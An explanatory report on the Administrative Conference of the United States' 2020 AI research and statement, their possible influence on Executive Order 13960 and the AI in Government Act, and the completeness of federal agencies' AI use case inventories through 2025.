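# The Administrative Conference of the United States and its influence on federal AI policy and AI use case inventories

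## What did the Administrative Conference find and advise about federal agencies' use of AI?

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a small, independent federal agency that studies how other agencies write regulations, decide individual claims, and hand out grants and benefits. It publishes research and recommends improvements. Its main work on artificial intelligence appeared in 2020. In February it released *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a study by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues at universities that was the first broad survey of what federal agencies were doing with AI. In December its members adopted a statement of advice, "Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Statement #20). Federal rules on the government's own use of AI began to appear at about the same time, notably Executive Order 13960, which first required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their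 AI uses. Whether ACUS influenced those rules depends partly on what it found and advised, and on how much weight its advice carries.

### Advice without force

ACUS has up to 101 members. According to ACUS, they include a Chair whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, ten other Council members chosen by the President, 50 senior officials from participating agencies, and 40 outside experts. Only the Chair is paid. Committees of members draft the recommendations, typically with help from consultants and staff, and the full membership votes on them, usually twice a year. At a meeting in January 2026, the members adopted all four proposals before them, according to ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026).

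ACUS's advice is not binding, as the agency acknowledged in a Federal Register notice on its 2011 recommendations. In a dispute over whether the President could dismiss a Council member at will, Circuit Judge Millett (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, said of ACUS that "its only power is to persuade". The advice does have a ready audience, since about half of ACUS's members are senior officials of the agencies it advises.

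The documents that guide federal agencies' use of AI differ in legal force. Agencies must obey statutes, which are laws passed by Congress. An executive order is a written directive from the President to federal officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it may have the force of law when it rests on power that the Constitution or a statute gives the President. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, coordinates the drafting of such orders, as Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*. OMB also issues memoranda instructing agencies on how to carry out a statute or an order. ACUS recommendations are not binding, so an agency doesn't have to act on one even if it agrees with it.

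### How the 2020 survey worked

David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford led the 2020 report with Catherine Sharkey of New York University (NYU) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. Sharkey was also a public member of ACUS, and Ho directed the Stanford RegLab, a research group that later reused the survey. According to Stanford Law School (2020), 30 Stanford students of law, computer science and engineering and five NYU law students helped with the report. The authors thank present and former public servants for advice and contacts, including Lynne Parker, then a senior AI official in the White House science office. According to ACUS, its Office of the Chair commissioned the report. A disclaimer at the front states that the opinions are the authors' own, so the report's proposals are not ACUS policy.

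The team began with an ACUS sourcebook of roughly 300 agencies, bureaus and offices. It removed 125 with fewer than 400 employees and another 21 that were military or intelligence bodies, for which reliable public information is hard to get. That left 142. (Four smaller bodies stayed in because they interested the researchers, including, a little oddly, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

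The study defined AI as machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. It excluded older systems that follow hand-written rules, ordinary statistical analysis, and automation that involves no learning. It counted as an AI use case any instance in which an agency "had considered using or had already deployed" such technology for a core function. This broad definition includes plans but excludes pure research, such as a Federal Reserve economist's machine-learning paper with little connection to the agency's duties.

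Between January and August 2019, the researchers searched the web for each agency's full name together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and read at least the first three pages of results. They searched each agency's own website for the same terms and checked what they found against an existing online database of government algorithms. Press releases, congressional testimony and the data-mining reports that agencies must file filled some gaps. During the pilot work, ACUS also sent a questionnaire to agency officials. The researchers dropped it as a basis for the count, reporting only that web searching had proved the most reliable method. They do not say whether officials failed to answer or answered badly. That information would be useful because the official inventories that came later depend on agencies reporting their own AI.

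### What it found

The searches found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45% of those studied. Agencies had fully deployed 53 of the use cases, about a third. The rest were plans, pilots or partial deployments. The executive summary describes the 64 agencies as having "experimented with" AI, which is slightly too strong because the count includes some that had only made plans.

Use was concentrated in a few agencies. The Office of Justice Programs had the most cases, with 12, followed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 10 and NASA with nine. The report attributes 70% of all cases to about 7% of agencies, or roughly ten agencies, but the top ten bureaus in its own table account for only 77 cases, about half. Grouping bureaus under the departments of Health, Justice and Homeland Security raises the top ten's share to about two-thirds, so the 70% figure probably rests on a similar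 grouping. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the report for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noticed that most adopters had substantial resources, while agencies working on immigration and veterans' affairs seemed to be doing little with AI.

Agency staff had built 84 of the tools (53%) in-house. This surprised the researchers, because much of the literature had focused on software bought from contractors.

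The computer scientists on the team also graded each use case for technical sophistication. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on neatly tabulated data counted as lower; a carefully tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, as medium; and deep learning applied to the patent examiners' manual as higher. The public documentation was too thin to grade 61% of cases. Only 12% of all cases received the top grade, or 31% of those the team could grade. The documentation gap seems the more important result, since it meant that an informed outsider usually could not tell what kind of system an agency was running.

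*Government by Algorithm* acknowledges several limits to its count of 157 AI use cases. The count was a snapshot of a fast-moving field and captured only what agencies or others had made public. The line between a working tool and research was sometimes unclear. Agencies also tended to advertise "predictive analytics" that was not machine learning, and the team had to decide from sparse descriptions what to exclude. The report warns that reasonable people could disagree about how sophisticated the tools were, and that the available documents probably lean toward older technology. It seems safest to read the 157 as the AI that was visible from outside in 2019, under one particular definition.

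### Facial recognition at the border

Because a count of AI tools gives little information about how each one works or what legal problems it may cause, *Government by Algorithm* also includes seven case studies based on extensive interviews with officials. These cover enforcement at the SEC, law enforcement at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), disability appeals at the Social Security Administration, patents and trademarks at the Patent and Trademark Office, drug safety at the Food and Drug Administration, public comments and complaints at the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and self-driving mail vehicles at the Postal Service.

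The CBP study describes how the agency came to use facial recognition. Congress authorized CBP in 2004 to collect biometric data from non-citizens entering the country. The agency tried fingerprints and iris scans before settling on facial recognition, partly because iris scanners often failed to capture a usable image and partly because the government already held a huge number of passport and visa photographs. The program began in 2017. A camera at the gate takes a picture, and software finds the face, converts it into a string of numbers and compares them with stored photographs. In June 2018, Orlando's airport became the first to use the system on all travelers, and at least seventeen others followed.

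Engstrom and colleagues then asked who understood and controlled the system. CBP had bought its software from contractors who closely guarded their methods. The agency could not explain the failures in an earlier trial of iris scanning because, in its words, "the specific cause of the failure could not be differentiated" in proprietary technology. The State Department had shared decades of passport photographs without asking the citizens in them. Travelers could opt out, but CBP had been slow to make this clear, and an audit of twelve flights found only sixteen people who had done so. One agreement with CBP's partners appeared to let airlines use the images commercially.

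CBP had also introduced facial recognition without notice and comment, the process in which agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington had held that the Transportation Security Administration needed to follow this process for airport body scanners. The authors thought the same reasoning might apply to face scans, although CBP could invoke exceptions for matters such as foreign affairs. No court had yet decided whether facial recognition was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, and Congress had never clearly authorized its use on US citizens.

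### Proposals: expertise, law and benchmarking

The CBP episode supports the report's strongest recommendation, that agencies build their own technical capacity. The report argues that contracting works well when the buyer can easily check quality, but badly when the task calls for judgment, so it "makes more sense for police cars than for police officers". An AI tool that helps decide claims has legal and policy choices written into its code, and an outside engineer may not know they are there. The best counterexample to CBP was the Social Security Administration, where an official named Gerald Ray worked in an office that could hire only lawyers. He looked for lawyers who could also program, and they built software that flags likely errors in draft disability decisions.

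Agencies developed 53% of the tools in-house, but the survey did not measure performance by source. The case for in-house work rests on examples like Ray's. It is also expensive. Federal pay caps put agencies at a disadvantage in hiring engineers, and many agencies ran on old systems. Social Security's data, for example, was spread across roughly 200 separate databases. Prize competitions were one cheaper alternative, but for half of the 28 in the survey, there was no public sign that the agency had adopted or meant to adopt the result.

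*Government by Algorithm* predicted that ordinary administrative law would matter more than the Constitution in holding agencies accountable for their use of AI. Administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for what they do, and machine-learning systems often cannot supply them. Disclosing how a tool works would help in some settings and backfire in others, since a fraudster who knows how the SEC's software picks its targets can write filings that evade it. Courts also generally decline to review an agency's choice of whom to pursue. The report argued that algorithms could weaken the case for this restraint, because code records in one place priorities that are otherwise spread across many investigators' judgments. It suggested that a tool might need notice and comment when staff have to use it, or when its threshold for labeling someone "high risk" displaces much human discretion.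 Another option was an oversight board with power to investigate agencies' AI and recommend changes. None of the agencies examined had a systematic procedure for testing its tools for bias.

Their most original proposal was "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency would have people decide a random share of cases without the algorithm and then compare the results.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year, using a tool that advises examiners whether to grant each one. The agency picks 500 claims at random and has examiners decide them without the tool. They grant 52% of these, but only 44% of the 9,500 claims they decide with the tool's advice. Because the agency picked the claims at random, the two groups should be about equally deserving, and with samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five percentage points. The tool is therefore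 probably lowering the grant rate by about eight points, which means about 760 extra refusals among the 9,500 claims.

After the examiners have finished, the agency can run the tool on the 500 set-aside claims. Suppose its advice matches their decisions 80% of the time, while examiners who see the advice beforehand follow it 97% of the time. Some of that difference may be examiners sensibly learning from the tool, but some is likely to be automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong.

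Benchmarking cannot show which decisions are right. The examiners working alone may have been too lenient, and human decisions are an inconsistent standard. Engstrom and colleagues report that some Social Security judges grant benefits in over 90% of cases and others in under 10%. An agency would have to spread the set-aside claims over many judges and recheck some of the files before concluding that the software was at fault. If the tool is better, the people in the random sample also get worse decisions. Still, the method needs no access to a contractor's code, which makes it attractive for systems like the one CBP had bought.

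### Statement #20

ACUS's members adopted Statement #20 on 16 December 2020. A statement is weaker than a recommendation, though it goes through the same committees and vote. According to ACUS's *Recommendations*, a statement typically sets out issues, comments or a study's conclusions without formally recommending anything.

It drew on two commissioned studies, the 2020 report and *Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (2020) by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. ACUS's entry for the *Framework* dates his final text to 8 December, only eight days before the vote, though committee members had already given him comments.

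In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese argued that agencies should compare a digital algorithm with the human decision-making already in place, which has its own flaws. Officials get tired, forget things, anchor on the first number they hear and carry racial and gender biases. He asked agencies to check first that the goal is precise enough to state mathematically, that there is plenty of data on repeated cases, and that the data keep up with a changing world. Asylum claims fit these preconditions poorly because each depends on one person's fear of persecution. If the preconditions hold, the agency should ask whether the tool would improve on current results for its own mission, for the people it deals with and for the wider public. It should also weigh the risk of lawsuits and public anger, which grows with the stakes and with how much the algorithm's output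 determines the decision. As the 2020 report did, he called for evidence from practice, and he suggested running an algorithm alongside human decision-makers for a trial period.

The two studies differ more on the law. Coglianese saw no general legal barrier to machine learning in government and expected few constitutional discrimination claims to succeed, because intent is hard to prove when a system is opaque. Engstrom and colleagues were more concerned, because technical research increasingly suggested that making an algorithm fair requires giving it data on race or sex. They thought this put the field "on a collision course" with constitutional doctrine that discourages the government from classifying people by those traits.

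*Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Mark Thomson, a deputy research director at ACUS, and John Cooney, a senior fellow there, describes how a committee wrote the Statement. Dozens of ACUS members and outside experts met four times and went through several drafts. The ten-page Statement has nine parts, which cover transparency, harmful bias, agencies' technical capacity, how agencies obtain AI systems, the data those systems use, privacy, security, decisional authority (how much a tool may decide) and oversight. Each part names risks and suggests ways to reduce them. Most of these subjects would appear on almost any government's list of concerns about AI, so a later policy that covers them was not necessarily influenced by ACUS.

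The Statement lists considerations and leaves the decisions to agencies. On decisional authority, for example, it warns that staff may trust a tool too much and that the public may object to machines making certain decisions, but it offers no test for when an agency has handed over too much authority. Thomson and Cooney gave two main reasons for this approach. Agencies have different tasks, priorities and constraints, and how to trade efficiency against the risks is a policy choice for each of them. The technology was also changing so fast that advice about particular tools would soon be out of date, whereas principles such as giving reasons and protecting privacy would last. They accepted that some readers would have liked more precise guidance on which uses were right or wrong, and said the committee had deliberately avoided those questions.

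## Did its work shape the 2020 executive order and the AI in Government Act?

ACUS's members adopted Statement #20 on 16 December 2020, too late for the finished Statement to shape either of that month's two sets of government-wide rules on agencies' own use of AI. President Trump had signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December. The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December, but the House had passed essentially the same wording in September. The 2020 report, released in February, is a more plausible influence. But the one clear use of its research in the official documents behind the order and the Act is a footnote in a Senate report, attached to a sentence that misstates the finding.

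### Requirements of the executive order

The order sets nine principles for the AI that agencies design, develop, buy or use outside defense and national security (Federal Register, 2020). The AI must be lawful and respect the nation's values, serve a definite purpose with benefits that significantly outweigh its risks, and be accurate at the task it was trained for. It must also be safe, secure against attack, and understandable to the experts and users who deal with it. Agencies must make clear who is responsible for the AI, document how it works, test it regularly, tell Congress and the public about it where they can, and be accountable for its safeguards.

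Section 5 of the order created the AI use case inventories. The Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, had 60 days to set the format. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned AI use cases, and had to prepare a new inventory every year. Agencies also had to check whether the AI they were already using complied with the order. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, they had to publish it, as far as was practicable and lawful, and draw up plans to fix or retire any application that did not comply.

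The order's inventory requirement has wide exemptions. Agencies leave out classified and sensitive uses, research and development, AI in national security systems, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt altogether. An easily missed cross-reference to another statute also exempts independent regulatory agencies, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had the second-highest number of use cases in the 2020 survey, does not have to file an inventory.

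Each agency had 30 days to name an official responsible for applying the principles. OMB had 180 days to post a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write. It apparently never posted one, according to FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*.

### Requirements of the AI in Government Act

The Act has four main parts, which AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces in full:

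- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, must run an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt the technology. Its mandate lasts five years.
- OMB must issue a memorandum within 270 days on how agencies should buy and use AI, remove barriers to it, and find and reduce discriminatory effects. A draft must go out for public comment first, and updates are due every two years for a decade.
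- Each agency must publish a plan for following the memorandum, or state in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to.
- The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, must create or update a job classification for AI work and forecast how many such employees each agency will need.

The executive order requires agencies to compile inventories, but the Act has no equivalent requirement. Its nearest provision directs the GSA center to collect and publish information about agencies' AI programs and pilots. As introduced in May 2019, the U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) came closer. It would have required every agency to "review the applications of artificial intelligence at the agency" and identify those that would most benefit the public. A Senate committee removed the review requirement when it rewrote the bill that November.

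### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–August 2019 | The Stanford and NYU team searches for federal AI use cases |
| 11 February 2019 | President Trump issues Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI |
| 8 May 2019 | Senators introduce the AI in Government Act |
| 6 November 2019 | A Senate committee approves a rewritten bill |
| 18 February 2020 | ACUS and the two law schools release the 2020 report |
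| 14 September 2020 | The House passes its version of the Act |
| 3 December 2020 | President Trump signs Executive Order 13960 |
| 16 December 2020 | ACUS's members adopt Statement #20 |
| 27 December 2020 | The AI in Government Act becomes law |

These dates make it hard to credit the 2020 report with the Act. Engstrom and colleagues described the Act as "recently proposed", and the May 2019 bill already included the center, the OMB memorandum, the agency plans and the job classification. GSA responded to the proposal by creating its AI center in October 2019, before Congress passed the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020).

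The research reached the public a little before the report came out. Fortune's *What companies can learn from the U.S. government's use of artificial intelligence* (2019) described Engstrom presenting preliminary findings at a Stanford conference in the week before the Senate committee's vote. The presentation still came more than five months after the original bill.

The 2020 report could in principle have influenced later changes to the bill's wording. Between the committee's version of November 2019 and the text the House passed, the center's life shrank from ten years to five, the memorandum's section on bias gained a reference to identifying the data used to train AI, and the word "privacy" disappeared from a list of things agencies should protect while removing barriers to AI. The addition on training data fits the report's concerns but could have come from many other sources, and the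 removal of "privacy" conflicts with those concerns.

Executive Order 13859 was a starting point for both measures. It launched the American AI Initiative, which focused on research, workforce training and technical standards. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Representative Cloud of Texas complained that it had not set the "necessary accountability or governing policies" for agencies' own AI, and argued that the Act would. Executive Order 13960 cites the 2019 order in its opening. The White House had also held a summit on AI in government in September 2019, with 175 leaders from government, industry and universities. Officials were therefore working on the subject well before the ACUS report was available.

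### A footnote in the Senate

The Senate committee's report on the bill, filed in June 2020, stated that "over 120 Federal agencies use some form of AI" in explaining why the law was needed. The footnote cites "Government by Algorithm", an online video by Engstrom and others dated 3 February 2020.

On that day Engstrom and Ho presented their forthcoming report at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *AI for Good Seminar Series* (2020) lists the talk, and the student newspaper covered it. According to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers discuss use of artificial intelligence in government agencies* (2020), Engstrom said that the team had canvassed 120 agencies and that 45% of them had tried AI or were using it. That would be 54 agencies. The committee seems to have taken the number of agencies examined for the number using AI, and so more than doubled the result. (The published report, which covered 142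 agencies, found 64.)

This is a documented but slight use of the research, made within four months of the talk. The committee had approved its version of the bill three months before the talk, so the figure helped to justify an existing text. The footnote credits Engstrom and does not mention ACUS, so a reader of the Senate report would not learn that a federal agency had commissioned the work.

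Speakers in the September House debate did not use the research. Cloud cited a 2018 IBM survey in which nearly half of the responding agencies had adopted AI, and a 2017 Deloitte estimate of the working hours that automation could save. The 2020 report, published seven months before the debate, also included a figure of nearly half, based on a systematic search.

ACUS's name does not appear in Executive Order 13960, the White House announcement of it, the Act, the Senate report or the September House debate.

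The order does not mention ACUS, which is stronger evidence against ACUS's influence because the order does credit other sources. It names the Defense Department's ethical principles of February 2020 and two sets of intelligence-community guidance from that July. The White House announcement, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, states that the order's nine principles build on them. The wording supports this. The Defense Department wanted to be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior, and the order asks agencies for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that performs inconsistently with its intended use. No comparable credit or shared wording links the order to ACUS. Still, officials can learn from a study without citing it, so the omission does not rule out influence.

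### Lynne Parker and the idea of an inventory

The best evidence for influence is Lynne Parker's connection to both the order and the survey. She worked in the White House science office for four years under Presidents Trump and Biden and led the interagency committee that drafted Executive Order 13960, according to FedScoop. She is also one of the eight current and former public servants whom Engstrom and colleagues thanked by name. She therefore knew about the survey and very likely saw its results.

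The survey also resembles the order's inventories in design. Both count use cases, include planned as well as working tools, and leave out pure research and military and intelligence bodies. The part of the 2020 report that presents the survey is titled "Taking Inventory".

But each of these similarities has an ordinary explanation. The researchers skipped military bodies for lack of public information, whereas the order left them out because those bodies already had their own principles. "Use case" is a common term in the technology industry. The researchers also counted only machine learning as AI, while the order uses a broader definition from a 2018 defense law as its reference point. The acknowledgment records help that Parker gave to the researchers but doesn't show that she took anything from them.

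The government also did not need outside researchers to suggest that it list its own AI. The agency-by-agency review in the May 2019 bill was a step toward such a list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a White House subcommittee on machine learning that was set up in 2016. Its duties include reporting every year on the status of unclassified AI applications across the government. If the subcommittee has had that duty since its early years, the idea of regularly taking stock of government AI is older than ACUS's project.

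In an account FedScoop published in 2023, Parker gave three purposes for the inventories: to improve public transparency, to let agencies see what others in government were using, and to inform policy on responsible use. The third resembles an argument in the 2020 report that sensible rules are hard to write without knowing what agencies do. But her quoted remarks do not mention the report or ACUS. Neither does *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (Parker, 2023), her statement to a Senate committee that year, although it discusses the inventories at some length. She was mainly explaining how to improve the inventories and had no particular reason to say where the idea came from, so the omission is weak evidence against the report's influence. The drafting committee's working papers, or a direct question to Parker, might settle the matter.

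### Nine principles and nine topics

The order has nine principles and ACUS's Statement has nine topics, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

| Topic in Statement #20 | Closest principle in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparent; understandable | Close |
| Harmful bias | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Partial: mentions civil rights, but not bias |
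| Technical capacity | None | The "accountable" principle requires staff training, and a separate section seeks outside experts |
| Obtaining AI systems | None | The principles cover purchases, but give no advice on buying versus building |
| Data | Responsible and traceable | Partial: asks agencies to document inputs |
| Privacy | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Partial: one item in a list |
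| Security | Safe, secure and resilient | Close, including some wording |
| Decisional authority | None | The "responsible and traceable" principle requires clear human roles, but does not address overreliance on AI |
| Oversight | Regularly monitored; accountable | Close |

Even the close matches are weak evidence of influence, because by 2020 an official drafting AI principles would have included transparency, security and monitoring even without ACUS. The Defense Department's list, which the order does credit, includes many of the same principles.

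A shared idea that few others were proposing would be far stronger evidence of influence. The obvious candidate is the 2020 report's prospective benchmarking, but neither the order nor the Act calls for it. The order's most distinctive requirement, the public inventory, has no counterpart in Statement #20.

The order calls for resilience against "systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation, and other malicious exploitation", which is too close to be a coincidence to the Statement's "vulnerabilities, manipulation, and other malicious exploitation". The order came before the final Statement, so ACUS may have taken the phrase from the White House, or both may have taken it from an earlier text. But ACUS's staff had posted a first version, the *Draft Statement on Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence 11.6.20* (2020), four weeks before the President signed the order, so the White House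 may also have borrowed from ACUS.

ACUS and OMB were in contact. On the day of the signing, ACUS published an OMB official's edits to its draft as *Public Comment from Jonathan Hill* (2020). The Statement cites an OMB memorandum of 17 November 2020 on regulating private-sector AI, but not the executive order. The committee's drafts of 6, 20 and 30 November are on ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) project page. Comparing them with Hill's edits would show whether the phrase came from OMB.

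## How complete are the agencies' AI inventories, and how was the 2020 survey used to check them?

Executive Order 13960 required most civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, but an agency without any AI did not have to say so. An outsider who found no inventory on an agency's website therefore couldn't tell whether the agency had no AI or had ignored the order. In December 2022, three Stanford researchers used the 2020 survey to distinguish these cases and found that about half of the agencies with known AI had published no inventory. The inventories have since grown a great deal, but they still omit some systems and much of the required detail.

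### Checking the inventories against the survey

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho made the comparison in Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). Ho also co-wrote the 2020 report.

A search for public AI inventories from 220 agencies found none for 168 of them, or 76%. That figure is hard to interpret, because a small commission with no inventory may well have had no AI to list.

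They then narrowed the group to the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that the 2020 report had linked to particular AI use cases. Of these, 23 had no public inventory, and having no AI was a much less likely explanation for them.

A department can publish a single inventory for all its bureaus, so a bureau without its own inventory may still have reported its AI. The researchers therefore also counted by parent agency, and the result barely changed.

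| Group | Number | No public inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies examined | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Agencies and sub-agencies with known AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Parent agencies with known AI | 23 | 11 | 48% |

(These figures follow the paper's own table, with which one sentence of its text conflicts.)

The 47% is only an approximate rate of noncompliance. The 2020 survey counted plans as well as working tools, and an agency may have dropped its plan by 2022. The order also let agencies leave out research and sensitive uses, so a few of the 23 may have had nothing they had to list. On the other hand, an agency that adopted its first AI tool in 2021 and published nothing would not be among the 49.

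A published inventory could also be incomplete. Lawrence and her colleagues noticed that the official list omitted Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Verification Service, the facial recognition system that the 2020 report had described in a case study. Secrecy is an unlikely reason for the omission, because airports had been using the system on travelers for years.

### The Government Accountability Office's audits

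For a December 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared agencies' AI inventories with the official instructions for compiling them and interviewed officials. The review covered 23 of the 24 large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. GAO left out the Defense Department because it had recently issued reports on that department.

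Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned use cases for fiscal year 2022, and three reported none. Most of these uses were still planned, and agencies said they were using AI in only about 200 cases.

Five of the 20 inventories gave full information for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as entries that did not state the project's stage or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

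This kind of audit is good at finding blank fields and wrong entries, but it is less suited to finding systems that an agency never listed, which requires an outside source of information. The Stanford comparison had such a source, but it gave little indication of whether the published entries were accurate. Both checks found serious problems.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen agencies needed to correct their inventories, and twelve needed to meet other requirements, such as planning for annual updates. Ten of the 19 agreed with their recommendations, and most of the others partly agreed or took no position. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and submitted its 2023 inventory as proof of progress, but GAO found that gaps remained.

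One recommendation concerned the roadmap of future guidance that OMB was supposed to have posted under the 2020 order. OMB objected that Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, had made a roadmap unnecessary. The auditors later accepted the 2023 order, with its list of tasks and deadlines, as a substitute.

In another report in July 2025, GAO said that the AI use cases reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, rose from 32 to 282. The total would have risen more, but the government clarified what counted as research and development, which lowered the numbers at NASA and the Department of Energy.

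### From an executive order to a statute

The rules for the inventories have changed several times. The Chief Information Officers Council published its first instructions in October 2021, about eight months after the deadline in the 2020 order. It revised them in 2023.

In December 2022, Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement through the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense legislation. According to GAO, the Act requires agencies to keep an inventory of current and planned AI use cases, share it with other agencies and make it public. A President can therefore no longer end the requirement by revoking an executive order. The Stanford paper came out the same month, too late to have had much effect on the Act.

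The Act also extended the inventory requirement to independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The 2020 order had exempted these agencies, but the Act's definition of "agency" includes them.

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, added reporting on risk. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, credits the memorandum with standardizing definitions and collecting information on possible harm. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) set out how agencies were to report, including any extensions or waivers of the memorandum's safeguards. Agencies also had to give overall figures for AI they did not list individually.

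M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025 and kept the inventory requirement. OMB first circulated a version of its new instructions dated 27 June inside the government. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described them as similar to the Biden administration's but slimmer. A 43-day government shutdown then delayed the process, and the final publication deadline was 28 January 2026.

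OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) divides AI uses into those that agencies must list individually and 20 common ones that they may report together. The common uses include transcribing meetings, writing first drafts, generating computer code and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. If staff in 30 offices use a chatbot to draft memos, the agency can report this once. It must still list any high-impact use separately, and M-25-21 requires safeguards for those uses.

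This saves a lot of paperwork, but it leaves what may be the government's most widespread use of AI out of the headline count. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. An agency's inventory may record such a deployment only as a line on a checklist.

The instructions are otherwise fairly strict. An agency that is unsure whether to list something should include it. It may withhold an entry from the public if the law allows, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Basic and applied research is exempt unless, for example, its purpose is to develop an application for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals.

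The instructions also address the problem the Stanford researchers faced by requiring any agency that uses no AI to notify OMB and post a notice on its website. If an outsider finds neither an inventory nor a notice, the agency has probably not complied. The instructions cite statutes, executive orders and OMB's own memoranda as their authority, and don't credit the Stanford paper or ACUS for the idea.

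No instructions for the 2026 inventories appear to have become public by early December 2026. Agencies may already have them, since the 2025 instructions began as an internal document.

### The 2025 inventory

The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 individual use cases from 56 agencies, and 445 of them are high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367. Veterans Affairs had almost half of the high-impact cases.

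*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Brookings, counts 41 agencies. This is probably lower than 56 because some of the 56 filed a return but had no individual use cases to list.

The published growth rates differ more. Government Executive reported an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings put it at 69%. Both use a 2025 total of 3,611, so the discrepancy comes from the figure for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, which gives an increase of about 105%. Brookings states that 351 use cases, or 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. This implies a 2024 total of about 2,130 and an increase of roughly 70%. The lower base probably comes from an early release of the 2024 data that lacked some agencies' submissions. If so, 70% is the better figure.

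Even 70% probably overstates how quickly agencies were adopting AI. NASA listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that there had been no major change in the agency's actual use. NASA had started including research and development projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide increase is about 51%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who conducted the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

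### Uneven reporting

Size explains much of the difference in how many use cases agencies report. Brookings found that the 13 large agencies, with about 15,000 or more employees each, reported 76% of the use cases in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. They averaged 211 each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. Part of this gap must reflect real differences in mission and budget. But small agencies may also lack the staff to find and describe their AI, and some offices told the researchers they were unsure what to report.

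Missing identification numbers make it hard to follow a system from one year to the next. The Brookings team had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for a little over 1,000 of them. Agencies had classed some of these use cases as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they classed 175 of those as high-impact, while 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that sort reports of threats to FBI field offices.

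The most serious gap is in the reporting on high-impact systems, the AI most likely to affect people. Agencies must report whether they have tested each deployed high-impact system, assessed its effects, arranged to monitor it and given people a way to appeal. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of these systems lacked some of the required information. An agency may have put a safeguard in place without reporting it, but the public can't check. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025. She thought the department might still be taking the same care without describing it.

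The inventories also provide little information about who builds the government's AI, one of the 2020 report's main concerns. More than half of the 2025 entries leave this out, though the instructions do not require every field for every project. Among the roughly 1,600 entries that include it, Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63% of projects, and in 72% of those in full use. In the 2020 survey, agency staff had built 53% of the tools themselves. Agencies may have moved away from the in-house development that the 2020 report recommended, but the missing data make it hard to be sure.

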